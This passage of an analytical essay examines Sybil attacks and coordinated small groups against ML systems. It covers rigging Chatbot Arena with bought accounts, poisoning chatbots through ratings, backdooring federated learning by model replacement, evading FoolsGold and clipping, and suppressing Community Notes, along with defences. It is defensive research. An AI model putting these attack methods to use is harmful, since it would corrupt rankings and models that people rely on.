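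Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one person from posing as many. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets five identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can get multiple identities accepted if honest members check newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it. The attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 accepted identities.

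Such gains reduce the number of dishonest people a system can withstand. If a system works with up to 30% false identities and each attacker can pass as ten people, it can withstand attacks from only 3% of its participants.

Douceur concluded that a system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are checked by everyone at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. He proved what goes wrong when these conditions fail, but his claim that no large system can meet them is a practical judgement, which I find convincing for the internet.

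Chatbots and leaderboards have a central operator, but an operator who sees only accounts can't tell which ones belong to the same person. Most operators therefore rely on checks by others, such as e-mail providers or phone companies. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for limiting each person to one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive for a large system. The authority that issues the certificates must also cancel lost and stolen ones.

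### Voting rules that make extra votes useless

An operator could instead choose a voting rule under which casting extra votes never helps. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every such rule that also treats all options alike and never makes a voter worse off for taking part. With some fixed probability, possibly zero, these rules choose an option at random. Otherwise they draw two options at random and choose the one that every voter prefers, or toss a coin between them if voters disagree.

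The case of two options shows why. Let *P(x, y)* be the chance that A wins with *x* votes against *y* for B, where both have at least one vote. If another vote for A raised this chance, an A supporter would gain by casting it under a false name. If it lowered the chance, an A supporter would gain by not voting. A rule that gives no reason to do either must keep the chance the same as *x* grows and, by the same reasoning, as *y* grows. So *P(100, 1)* equals *P(1, 1)*, which must be one half because the rule treats both options alike.

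These rules protect against false names by ignoring nearly all the information in the votes. The first dissenter can also turn a certain result into a coin toss with one genuine vote. On Chatbot Arena, where voters are rarely unanimous about two models, such a rule would produce an almost random ranking.

The result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), gave each extra vote a cost *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have votes and A is ahead, the best rule is

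*chance that A wins = the smaller of 1 and 0.5 + c × A's lead*.

An extra vote raises A's chance of winning by at most *c*, the cost of that vote, so it is never worth more than it costs. With *c* at 0.15, a lead of one vote gives A a 65% chance, and a lead of four guarantees that A wins. As the number of voters grows, the lead usually becomes large enough for the majority's choice to win.

But online accounts are so cheap that *c* can be tiny. If an account costs 10 cents and winning is worth $10,000, *c* is 0.00001, and A needs a lead of 50,000 votes to be sure of winning. The operator would also have to know how much winning is worth to the most motivated attacker.

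The rule also fails when people share the cost. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If both A supporters cast an extra vote, each pays 0.15 and A's chance rises by 0.30, so both gain. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such groups, but it responds much less to the votes. When *c* is 0.1 and the electorate is very large, it chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time, even if two-thirds of voters prefer the other.

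### What 900 accounts cost

If no useful voting rule can make false votes worthless, an operator can still make them expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues give a formula for the cost in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*:

*total cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the detector*

Here *N* is the number of actions the attack needs and *m* is the most that one account can perform. The detector, which cost up to $440, is the classifier that recognises the target model's replies. If the operator limits each account to 50 interactions, the 45,000 that moved Gemini from second place to first would take 900 accounts.

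The University of Cambridge tracks the cost of fake accounts through its Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). Most large platforms text new users a code to confirm that they have a phone, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers to receive these codes. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices of $0.10 for a UK number, $0.26 for a US one and $4.93 for a Japanese one in the year to July 2025. The table uses these prices to estimate the cost of the simulated attack, including $440 for the detector and assuming that actions are free.

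| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Total at $0.10 each | Total at $0.26 each | Total at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $440 | $440 | $445 |
| 500 | 90 | $449 | $463 | $884 |
| 50 | 900 | $530 | $674 | $4,877 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $890 | $1,610 | $22,625 |

A strict limit on interactions per account is a weak defence when accounts are cheap. Cutting the limit from 500 interactions to 50 adds $81 to the cost of the attack at the UK price for accounts, and almost $4,000 at the Japanese price.

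These totals are rough. The index measures the price of a phone verification, which may differ from the price of an account the Arena would accept. COTSI's *Methodology* gives a typical price of about 50 cents, which would bring the total for 900 accounts to $890. The formula also leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of hiding that one person controls all the accounts. But promoting a newly released model might take only about 3,500 interactions, or 70 accounts.

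Poisoning a chatbot through user ratings could require even fewer accounts. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned ratings in their main experiments. If a developer accepted ten ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts, which would cost about $10 at the typical price. COTSI lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell verifications. The low price suggests that the cost of accounts would not prevent an attack on ChatGPT, but it does not show that the attack would work.

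### Making each action expensive

Raising the price of an action affects the total more predictably, because the attacker pays it 45,000 times, so each extra cent adds $450. An operator could require a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be hard for software, before each vote. Automated solving services charge for each puzzle, so this costs the attacker money, but honest visitors have to solve the puzzles too.

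Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest that rejecting votes on previously used prompts, or giving them less weight, may work better. The attacker would then have to collect sample replies and train a new detector for every prompt, which would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. A developer promoting its own model could avoid most of this expense by planting a hidden statistical pattern in the model's replies, or by checking them against its own records. The rule would also reject or reduce the weight of honest people's votes on common questions.

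### Phone checks and rate limits

Relying on phone checks means treating phone companies as the authority Douceur said was necessary. But phone companies supply numbers, and one person can hold thousands of them. A single SIM card can also verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so vendors can spread its cost over many sales.

The Cambridge researchers tried buying verifications for US Facebook accounts. Those from one large vendor worked only 21% of the time, while those from another worked over 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and block, or physical SIM cards, which look like those of ordinary customers. If a vendor charges for failed attempts, a 21% success rate raises the effective price of a 26-cent verification to about $1.24. *SMS PVA*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, warns that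 the supply of numbers is now so large that blocking known offenders and internet-based numbers is not enough.

Blocking internet-based numbers also excludes honest people. In a Hacker News discussion of the index, *Price of a bot army revealed across online platforms*, one commenter with no mobile contract said they bought verifications to open legitimate personal accounts because most sites rejected their internet number. Phone checks also cause problems for people who share a phone, and require everyone else to give the operator a number that may identify them.

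Stricter rules on SIM cards can raise the price of fake accounts. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID requirements. But these rules protect a platform only if an account's country of origin matters there. Before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where users can see which country a number belongs to. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another. If a leaderboard accepts phone numbers from any country, an attacker can buy them wherever they are cheapest.

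A rate limit usually caps activity within a set period, so an attacker who takes longer needs fewer accounts. With a limit of 50 interactions a day, 900 accounts could finish the Arena attack in one day, or 30 accounts in a month. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the activity of ordinary users, for instance the median. That would restrict up to half of honest users, including those who have tested the models most thoroughly.

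### Using friendships as evidence

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed in 2006, relies on attackers having trouble making real friends. An attacker can invent any number of accounts and connect them to one another, but may persuade only a few honest people to connect with them. In that case, only a few links join the fake accounts to the rest of the network.

To check an account, SybilGuard follows random paths along friendships from the checker and from the account, and accepts the account if the paths meet. Paths from two honest people usually meet. Paths from fake accounts must first cross one of the few friendships that link them to honest people, which limits how many fake accounts the system can accept. For a network of *n* people, that limit grows roughly as *√n × log n* for each link. In a network of a million, one such friendship could therefore let in more than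 a thousand fake accounts.

The method also depends on honest people being careful about whom they befriend. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Zhi Yang and colleagues, 2011) found that fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, mostly connected to real users and rarely formed close groups of their own. SybilGuard can also reject honest newcomers and members of isolated communities, because they have few links to everyone else. A chatbot or leaderboard usually has no record of friendships, so its operator would have to get one elsewhere and would learn who knows whom.

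### Looking for accounts that behave alike

FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, looks at what the participants contribute. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. They reasoned that devices controlled by one attacker would push the model in the same direction, while honest users' data would differ enough to push it in various directions. The server adds up each device's past updates and compares the totals by their cosine similarity:

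*similarity of u and v = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)*

Two devices have a similarity of 1 if their totals point in the same direction and 0 if the totals are unrelated. Each device's weight starts at one minus its highest similarity to any other device, and the server then adjusts it further. An attacker can therefore lose influence by posing as many devices. Suppose nine fake devices have a similarity of 0.98 to one another. Each starts with a weight of 0.02, so together they start with 0.18, while one honest device whose highest similarity is 0.30 starts with 0.70.

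An attacker can try to evade FoolsGold's similarity check by adding differences that cancel out. If one device sends the update (1, 5) and another sends (1, −5), their similarity is about −0.92, so they don't look like copies. Their average is (1, 0), which still pushes the model in the intended direction. A limit on the size of updates makes this harder, because the added numbers take up most of the permitted size. FoolsGold offers little protection against an attacker who uses only one device, because that device's update has no copy to be compared with.

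Honest users with very similar data can lose influence too. Members of a small language community might all teach a phone keyboard the same words, and FoolsGold could wrongly treat their similar updates as coordinated. FoolsGold also requires the server to see each device's updates separately, and these can reveal information about the user's data. This conflicts with secure aggregation, which protects privacy by showing the server only the combined update.

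### Fake users run by AI

Language models make it easier to give each fake account its own behaviour. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents. Tools for detecting coordinated accounts generally look for activity too similar to be independent, so agents that vary their language and posting times could escape detection.

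AI agents probably don't make accounts much cheaper to open, because the attacker still needs a phone number for each one. They can make actions cheaper by writing the prompts and messages, and they may let each account do more before it attracts attention. If better imitation of real users raised the number of safe interactions per account from 10 to 50, the Arena attack would need 900 accounts instead of 4,500. This would weaken the defence most where accounts are expensive, saving the attacker nearly $18,000 at the Japanese price but only $360 at 10 cents per account.

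Some evidence suggests that such accounts are already in use. The University of Cambridge mentions a study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to run automated conversations. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by people. But their article is a policy argument and does not measure how much AI reduces the cost of running a convincing fake user or how often detectors miss one.

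Running many fake accounts also doesn't guarantee that people will change their minds. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's human-run Twitter operation of 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Influencing a leaderboard with fake votes is easier, because the software counts them whether or not anyone finds the accounts persuasive.

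Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could fill the web with false text that ends up in models' weights. But the fine-tuning study they cite for this, by Bowen and colleagues, did not test whether such text would reach a developer's training data.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

If fake accounts become hard to recognise by their behaviour, operators may ask for proof that each account belongs to a different person. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this. An issuer, such as a government, checks a person once and gives them a single digital credential, which they can use to create one pseudonym on each website. The site can limit each person to one account without learning their name, and two sites can't link a person's pseudonyms to each other.

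This supplies the authority that Douceur's result requires, but how well it works depends on the issuer's checks. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person could open five accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks such as face or iris scans create privacy risks, and that criminals can take over verified accounts. A rule requiring real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously and repeating the check periodically to limit hijacking.

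They also propose a symbolic subscription fee, which needs no proof of identity. A fee of $1 per account would add $900 to the cost of the Arena attack with 900 accounts. It would also deter some honest visitors, particularly those without a payment card, leaving the leaderboard with fewer honest votes to outweigh the false ones.

People can still sell the use of their credentials. If 900 people each accepted $5 to lend theirs, the Arena attack would cost $4,940 including the detector, about the same as with Japanese phone numbers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire many real users to vote.

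## What can an organised group of real users achieve?

Fans, workers and campaigners sometimes act together unpaid, using their own accounts and genuine data. They form a collective if they change their data in an agreed way to influence a model. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a news report about Taylor Swift fans who shared tips for making her old album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new recording of it. Some Twitter users shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, to keep the site's software from promoting the posts. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a group must be to be sure of changing a model.

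### What a group can guarantee

Hardt and colleagues mainly study classifiers, models that assign a label to each record. On a freelancing site, the record might be a résumé and the label a skill. A share *α* of the users forms the collective. To plant a signal, members add something distinctive to their records, such as an unusual character, and attach the label they want. Success, *S*, is the share of ordinary records that the trained model gives that label once someone adds the signal to them. It is at least

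*S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)*

Here *ξ* is the share of everyone else's records that already carry the signal. *Δ* is the largest lead that another label has over the group's label among those records. If 90% of them have a rival label and 10% have the group's, the lead is 0.8. The last term allows for a model that falls short of an ideal classifier, which would always give an input its most common label in the data.

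For an ideal classifier, *ε* is zero and the rest of the formula can be calculated from numbers of people. The product of *(1 − α)/α* and *ξ* is the number of outsiders whose records carry the signal, divided by the number of members. If 1,000 members use a signal that ten outsiders also have, and those outsiders all have a different label from the members, success is at least 1 − 10/1,000, or 99%. The table applies the formula to an invented site with a million users and an ideal classifier.

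| Signal | Share of other records that carry it | Rival label's lead | Success guaranteed to 1,000 members | Members needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused trigger | 0% | | 100% | 1 |
| Rare phrase | 0.001% | 1 | 99% | 100 |
| Common phrase, opinion almost evenly split | 10% | 0.02 | None | 19,600 |
| Common phrase, opinion settled | 10% | 0.8 | None | 444,000 |

This is the formal reason a tiny group can control a model's response to an unused trigger but can't easily change a common answer. As the site grows, only the common answer becomes harder to change.

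In the first row, an ideal classifier would learn an unused trigger from one member, but real models need repetition, such as the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. The formula doesn't predict how much repetition they need.

"None" in the table means that the formula gives no guarantee. It doesn't prove that the group fails, but a simple case shows why failure is likely. Suppose the common phrase is the whole record, so everyone who uses it submits the same input. An ideal classifier then predicts the majority label for that input, and 1,000 members cannot overcome a lead of about 80,000 records. About 74,000 members could. This is fewer than 80,000 because each person who joins the group also leaves the other side. The table's figure of 444,000 is higher because it covers the least favourable arrangement of the honest records.

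### Groups with less control, and signals to erase

Members may be able to edit their records but not the labels. In that case, those who already have the wanted label add the signal and the rest do nothing. The guarantee for an ideal classifier becomes

*S ≥ 1 − ((1 − p) / (p × α)) × ξ*

where *p* is the smallest chance that any record has the wanted label in the honest data. If *p* is 10%, the 1,000 members with the rare phrase are still sure of 91% success. If it is 0.1%, they are sure of nothing, because some records point so clearly to another label that the signal may not override the evidence.

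A collective may instead want the model to ignore something, which Hardt and colleagues call erasing a signal. Video makers might not want a video's length to affect its ranking. Each member keeps the video as it is but gives it the label that would be most likely if nobody knew its length. Success is the share of videos whose label stays the same when the length is hidden, and for an ideal classifier it is at least

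*S ≥ 1 − 2 × ((1 − α) / α) × τ*

*τ* (tau) measures how much the length reveals about the label beyond the rest of the record. If knowing the length changes the label's probabilities by at most 0.01 on average, a group with 10% of the users is guaranteed 82% success, while one with 1% has no guarantee. Erasing a signal tends to take a larger group than planting a rare one because the unwanted pattern appears in everyone's data. Members also need to know which labels are typical, which they can estimate by pooling their records.

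### Freelancers' résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested planted signals on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of them to recognise up to ten computing skills. To simulate a collective, they selected some of the résumés at random and inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words. They then added the dash to all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted a chosen skill.

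When members could change labels as well as text, fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data, were enough to control the model's predictions. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés already labelled with the chosen skill. That was roughly 250 to 1,250 résumés, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the skill was. The model then reliably listed the skill among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first.

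Two further tests support the theory. Replacing some of the honest labels with random ones made the text-only method much more successful, because the competing evidence was weaker. More training also helped the collective, since a model that fits its data more closely also picks up the planted pattern. A platform therefore can't assume that improving its model will protect it from this kind of influence.

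The easier method may be unrealistic, though, because freelancers might not control the labels a platform trains on. The researchers changed stored records, so no group of freelancers had to agree on a symbol or keep it secret from the platform.

A document has the same effect on training whoever wrote it, though studies of poisoned chatbots usually assume one attacker. If 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, 250 volunteers could plant one by supplying a page each, even under a limit of one document per person, provided that the pages reached the training data.

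### Fans and playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied a group of fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. Each fan adds the song to one existing playlist and changes nothing else. The researchers trained a public version of the streaming service Deezer's recommender on a million real Spotify playlists, after adding the song to some of them in this way.

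The song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow others, and nearly half of the tracks in the data occurred only once. If a fan puts the new song directly after a very rare one, that playlist may supply most of the evidence about what follows the rare song. The table compares this method with inserting the song at random. The gain is the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of playlists that the fans had altered.

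| Playlists altered | Share | Gain, after a rare song | Gain, random position | Test playlists that got the song, after a rare song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

Larger groups did better by putting the song just before popular ones, which concentrates their effort on a few common situations. With 20,000 playlists the gain was about 10, so roughly a fifth of test playlists received the song. The size of the smallest effective group is less certain. The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 25 with 60 playlists, but its results give the same gain for 0.025% of the playlists, which would be about 250.

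Fans would have to find out which songs are rare. The researchers estimated this from Spotify's public play counts for 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the gain it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

The fans did little damage to other people's recommendations. Even when they controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the model's recommendations of their song displaced a relevant one. The lost recommendations were spread across artists of varying popularity.

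### Joining, free-riding and rival groups

A successful group can earn money for its members. *Performative Prediction* (2023) shows that if a platform's promotion adds a fixed amount to what an item earns, and the planted signal doesn't affect sales by itself, members gain on average at least that amount times the success rate *S*. If a promotion is worth $100 and the success rate is 90%, members gain at least $90 each on average.

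But a person may do better by letting others make the effort. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, joining costs *c* and outsiders receive a fraction *γ* of the benefit. A selfish person joins only if

*S > c / (1 − γ)*

If the full benefit is worth 1, joining means giving up 0.2, and outsiders receive half the benefit, everyone has a reason to join once the group is large enough for 40% success. Until then, an organiser has to offer some other reward.

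Groups can also interfere with each other. Suppose 1,000 people plant a signal for one label and 400 others use the same signal for a different one. For the first group, the 400 are outsiders who contradict it, and its guarantee falls from 100% to 60%. Two groups with different rare signals would hardly affect each other, but in practice a group will seldom know its rivals' plans. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) notes that earlier research mostly considered one group with one goal. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and relates their success to their sizes and how far their aims agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) takes a statistical approach to the same situation.

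Even a group without rivals doesn't know the whole population's data, although the original theory often assumes it does. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, argue that members need to estimate their effect beforehand because changing their data may put them at risk. The paper develops strategies based on what a group can infer from the data it sees. It also suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. One likely reason is that a group with a given share of the users has more members on a larger platform, and so more records for its estimates.

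### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a deployed system designed to stop one like-minded group from deciding the result. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its formula for a predicted rating:

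*rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)*

The constant *μ* is the general tendency to approve of notes, about 0.17 in the real data. The software estimates the other values from past ratings, using a form of the matrix factorisation found in recommender systems. It publishes notes with helpfulness above 0.4 and leaning between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose half the raters have a leaning of +1 and half −1, and all are equally strict. If everyone rates a note 1, the formula fits with a helpfulness of 0.83 and no leaning, so the software publishes the note. If only one side rates it 1 and the other rates it 0, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.33 and a leaning of 0.5, and the note stays hidden. Adding more supporters from the first side does little, because the note's leaning already accounts for their approval. (The real software also pulls all the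 values towards zero, which this example ignores.)

Requiring agreement makes it harder to promote a note but gives opponents something close to a veto. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters in each run. They matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to X's data. Some of the simulated raters deliberately marked down notes that deserved publication.

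| What the bad raters marked down | Honest raters | Share of bad raters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful notes | Not polarised | About 12% | Software published no helpful notes |
| One side's helpful notes | Not polarised | About 20% | Software published none of that side's helpful notes |
| One side's helpful notes | Polarised, or rated mainly one side's notes | As little as 5% | Software left 90% of that side's helpful notes unpublished |

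In the second case, the other side's notes were unaffected. X tries to exclude unreliable raters by ignoring anyone whose ratings match the final decision less than two-thirds of the time. This worked while there were few bad raters. In the first case, once they reached about 12%, they changed the decisions themselves, so their ratings appeared reliable.

The simulated raters tried only to suppress notes, not to promote unhelpful ones, and the proportion of unhelpful notes that the software published barely changed. To promote an unhelpful note, a group would probably need members on both sides, or members who had built up rating histories that made them appear to come from both sides.

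Suppressing all of one side's notes would take about 231,000 people, or 20% of the 1,153,498 raters in X's data from June 2025. A note had 71 ratings on average, so 18 extra raters would make up about a fifth of the new total. Targeting a single note seems the more practical attack, but Truong and colleagues did not test whether so small a group could block one.

They found no actual attack and did not look for one, since outsiders cannot see why a volunteer rates a note badly. Between January 2021 and January 2025, the real system published 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average of 26 hours. In the simulations, honest raters alone left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished under fairly favourable conditions. A low publication rate is therefore poor evidence of sabotage. A sudden fall in the rate for one side's notes would be better evidence, but the operator would need a reliable way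 to tell which side a note is on, and the software's own estimates become less accurate under attack.

### Leverage or manipulation

Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". They have in mind workers whose pay and visibility depend on software they can't negotiate with. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places such groups in a tradition of "data leverage", in which users bargain by withholding or changing the data a company needs. A small group of musicians or minority-language speakers may have no other way to influence a model built around the majority.

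Gauthier and colleagues call the same behaviour "collusion", and it can harm other people. An employer who hires a web developer because of a planted dash may get someone who can't build websites. *Performative Prediction* mentions research on how drivers could raise prices on ride-hailing platforms, which would benefit them at their passengers' expense. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that already popular artists, or one person who controls many playlists, could use the playlist method.

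The formulas account for the size of the group, the rarity of the signal and the strength of the opposing data, but not for why members want the change or whether it is fair. They give the same result for 1,000 freelancers as for one person with 1,000 fake accounts. Researchers can measure some of the harm to others, as Baumann and Mendler-Dünner did with displaced songs, but deciding how much harm is acceptable requires judging whose interests should count. An operator who limits the influence of every small group will weaken the freelancers' campaign as well as the fraud.

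## Can robust averages and voting rules limit a small group's pull?

An operator who can't tell which contributors are dishonest can still combine their data in a way that limits each contributor's influence. This limit matters most in federated learning, because a tampered device can send the server numbers of any size.

### One enlarged update

In each round of federated learning, the server averages the changes from a random selection of devices. If it selects *m* devices, an attacker who wants the model to change by *d* can send *m × d*, because averaging divides it by *m*. Late in training, the honest devices' changes mostly cancel out, so they interfere little with the attack.

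Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that one device can replace the shared model in a single round. They simulated a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, treating 83,293 Reddit users as separate devices and selecting 100 per round. The attacker trained a copy of the model to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, then multiplied the resulting change by 100. The shared model immediately began finishing the sentence with that word almost every time, without losing accuracy elsewhere. Training by honest users gradually weakened the backdoor, but even a poor one lasted more than 20 rounds.

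An attacker who controlled 8 of 80,000 devices reached an average success rate of 50%. An attacker who could only poison the devices' data needed far more devices, but the paper gives two different figures, 400 in its introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results.

### Clipping, trimming and the median

The simplest defence is clipping. The server sets a maximum length *τ* and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

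*clipped update = update × τ / length of update*

Suppose four honest devices send the updates (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). An attacker sends (−30, 40), an update of length 50. With the clipping threshold *τ* set to 5, clipping shrinks the attacker's update to (−3, 4) and leaves the honest updates unchanged.

Two other rules treat each position in the list separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

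| Rule | Combined update | Share of bad participants it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−4.4, 9.6) | None |
| Clipping, then mean | (1.0, 2.4) | No fixed share; the possible harm grows with it |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (1.7, 2.3) | The share dropped at each end, here 20% |
| Median | (2, 2) | Just under half |

Here, a method withstands attackers if it keeps the result within the range of the honest values, as with the breakdown point. Attackers can still move the result within that range.

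Clipping reduces some backdoors much more than others. According to *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping updates to a maximum length of 10 cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% in image recognition, but left it at 60% to 70% on Reddit text. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found that clipping with a little added noise reduced backdoors without hurting overall performance, in tests where honest devices also held correctly labelled examples of whatever the attacker targeted.

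Rare phrases are harder to protect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53 to make the keyboard finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", but only 27 when they replaced "is" with the much rarer word "tastes". With clipping and added noise, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the devices in a round. Stricter settings stopped it but greatly reduced the keyboard's accuracy.

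### Small changes that pass

An attacker can also avoid extreme values. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that small changes to many parameters could defeat the defences of the time. If the attacker in the example sends (3, 3), the update is identical to an honest one, so no rule can reject it for being unusual, but it still moves the trimmed mean from (2, 2) to (2.3, 2.3).

Small shifts in individual parameters add up in a large model. Shifting each of a million parameters by 0.01 moves the model a Euclidean distance of 10. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without stronger assumptions about the honest updates, the error of the median and trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of parameters.

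Recruiting more honest devices helps only if it reduces the attackers' share. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) found that the trimmed mean's error is roughly proportional to

*α/√n + 1/√(n × m)*

where *α* is the share of bad devices, *n* the number of examples on each device and *m* the number of devices. As *m* grows, the second term disappears but the first remains. More examples per device reduce both, because honest updates then agree more closely and leave an attacker less room.

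Recent tests confirm that the type of attack matters. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, trained a ten-class image classifier with ten honest devices and four attackers in each round. With the trimmed mean, the model reached 74% accuracy when the attackers simply enlarged their updates. Accuracy fell to 39% under the small-changes attack and to 13%, barely better than guessing, under another carefully designed attack. The training method gave extra weight to devices on which the model performed poorly, which may have made the attackers harder to screen out.

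### How many devices an attacker could control

Four attackers among 14 devices is a far larger share than anyone is likely to control in a large system. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier studies assumed attackers controlled up to 25% of devices. For a keyboard with a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones.

They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who only poisons data, and 0.01% for one who takes over devices and sends false updates. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each. The table shows the accuracy they report under attacks meant to cause general damage, with plain averaging and no added defence.

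| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Images | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures are uncertain, because another passage in the paper gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for false updates. With clipping or the trimmed mean, losses at these shares were at most about one point on every task.

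Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this resilience to the random selection of devices. If the server chooses 50 devices per round and an attacker controls 0.01% of all devices, the attacker takes part in only about one round in 200.

The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look because the researchers recorded the highest accuracy each model reached at any point in training. A model that an attacker later ruined could still score well. The researchers also say that one false update is enough to ruin a model under plain averaging, which they describe as the only rule deployed systems used at the time.

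The study also left out backdoors. Its realistic maximum of 0.01% is the same share as the 8 devices in 80,000 that gave Bagdasaryan and colleagues a 50% success rate against an undefended model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic in practical systems but says it can be highly effective. The evidence supports clipping as a protection against sabotage by a tiny group that needs little computation, but doesn't show that clipping would stop the same group from planting a backdoor.

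### Raters who earn their influence

A recommender can track each account's record and give more influence to accounts that have been right before. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposes a rule that does this separately for each person who receives recommendations.

Suppose the system predicts that Alice will give a film 3, and another user's rating raises the prediction to 3.5. If Alice later gives the film 4, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25, so the rater earns 0.75 in credit. If she gives it 2, the error rises from 1 to 2.25 and the rater loses 1.25. The limiter shrinks each rating's effect in advance so that the worst possible loss never exceeds the rater's credit plus a small allowance, *c/n*.

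Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage the operator will accept. An attacker with *n* accounts can therefore do at most *c* net damage to Alice's predictions, however many honest raters there are. The attacker can still build up credit with accurate ratings and use it to promote one bad film, but the earlier ratings will have helped Alice almost as much as the last one harms her. The limit doesn't cover indirect harm, such as a rating that distorts later predictions.

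Honest newcomers also start with almost no influence. If each useful rating increased a rater's influence by half, someone who started at a thousandth of full influence would need about 17 useful ratings to reach it, and someone who started at a millionth would need about 34. The system could then protect against a thousand times as many fake accounts while only doubling the number of useful ratings a newcomer needs.

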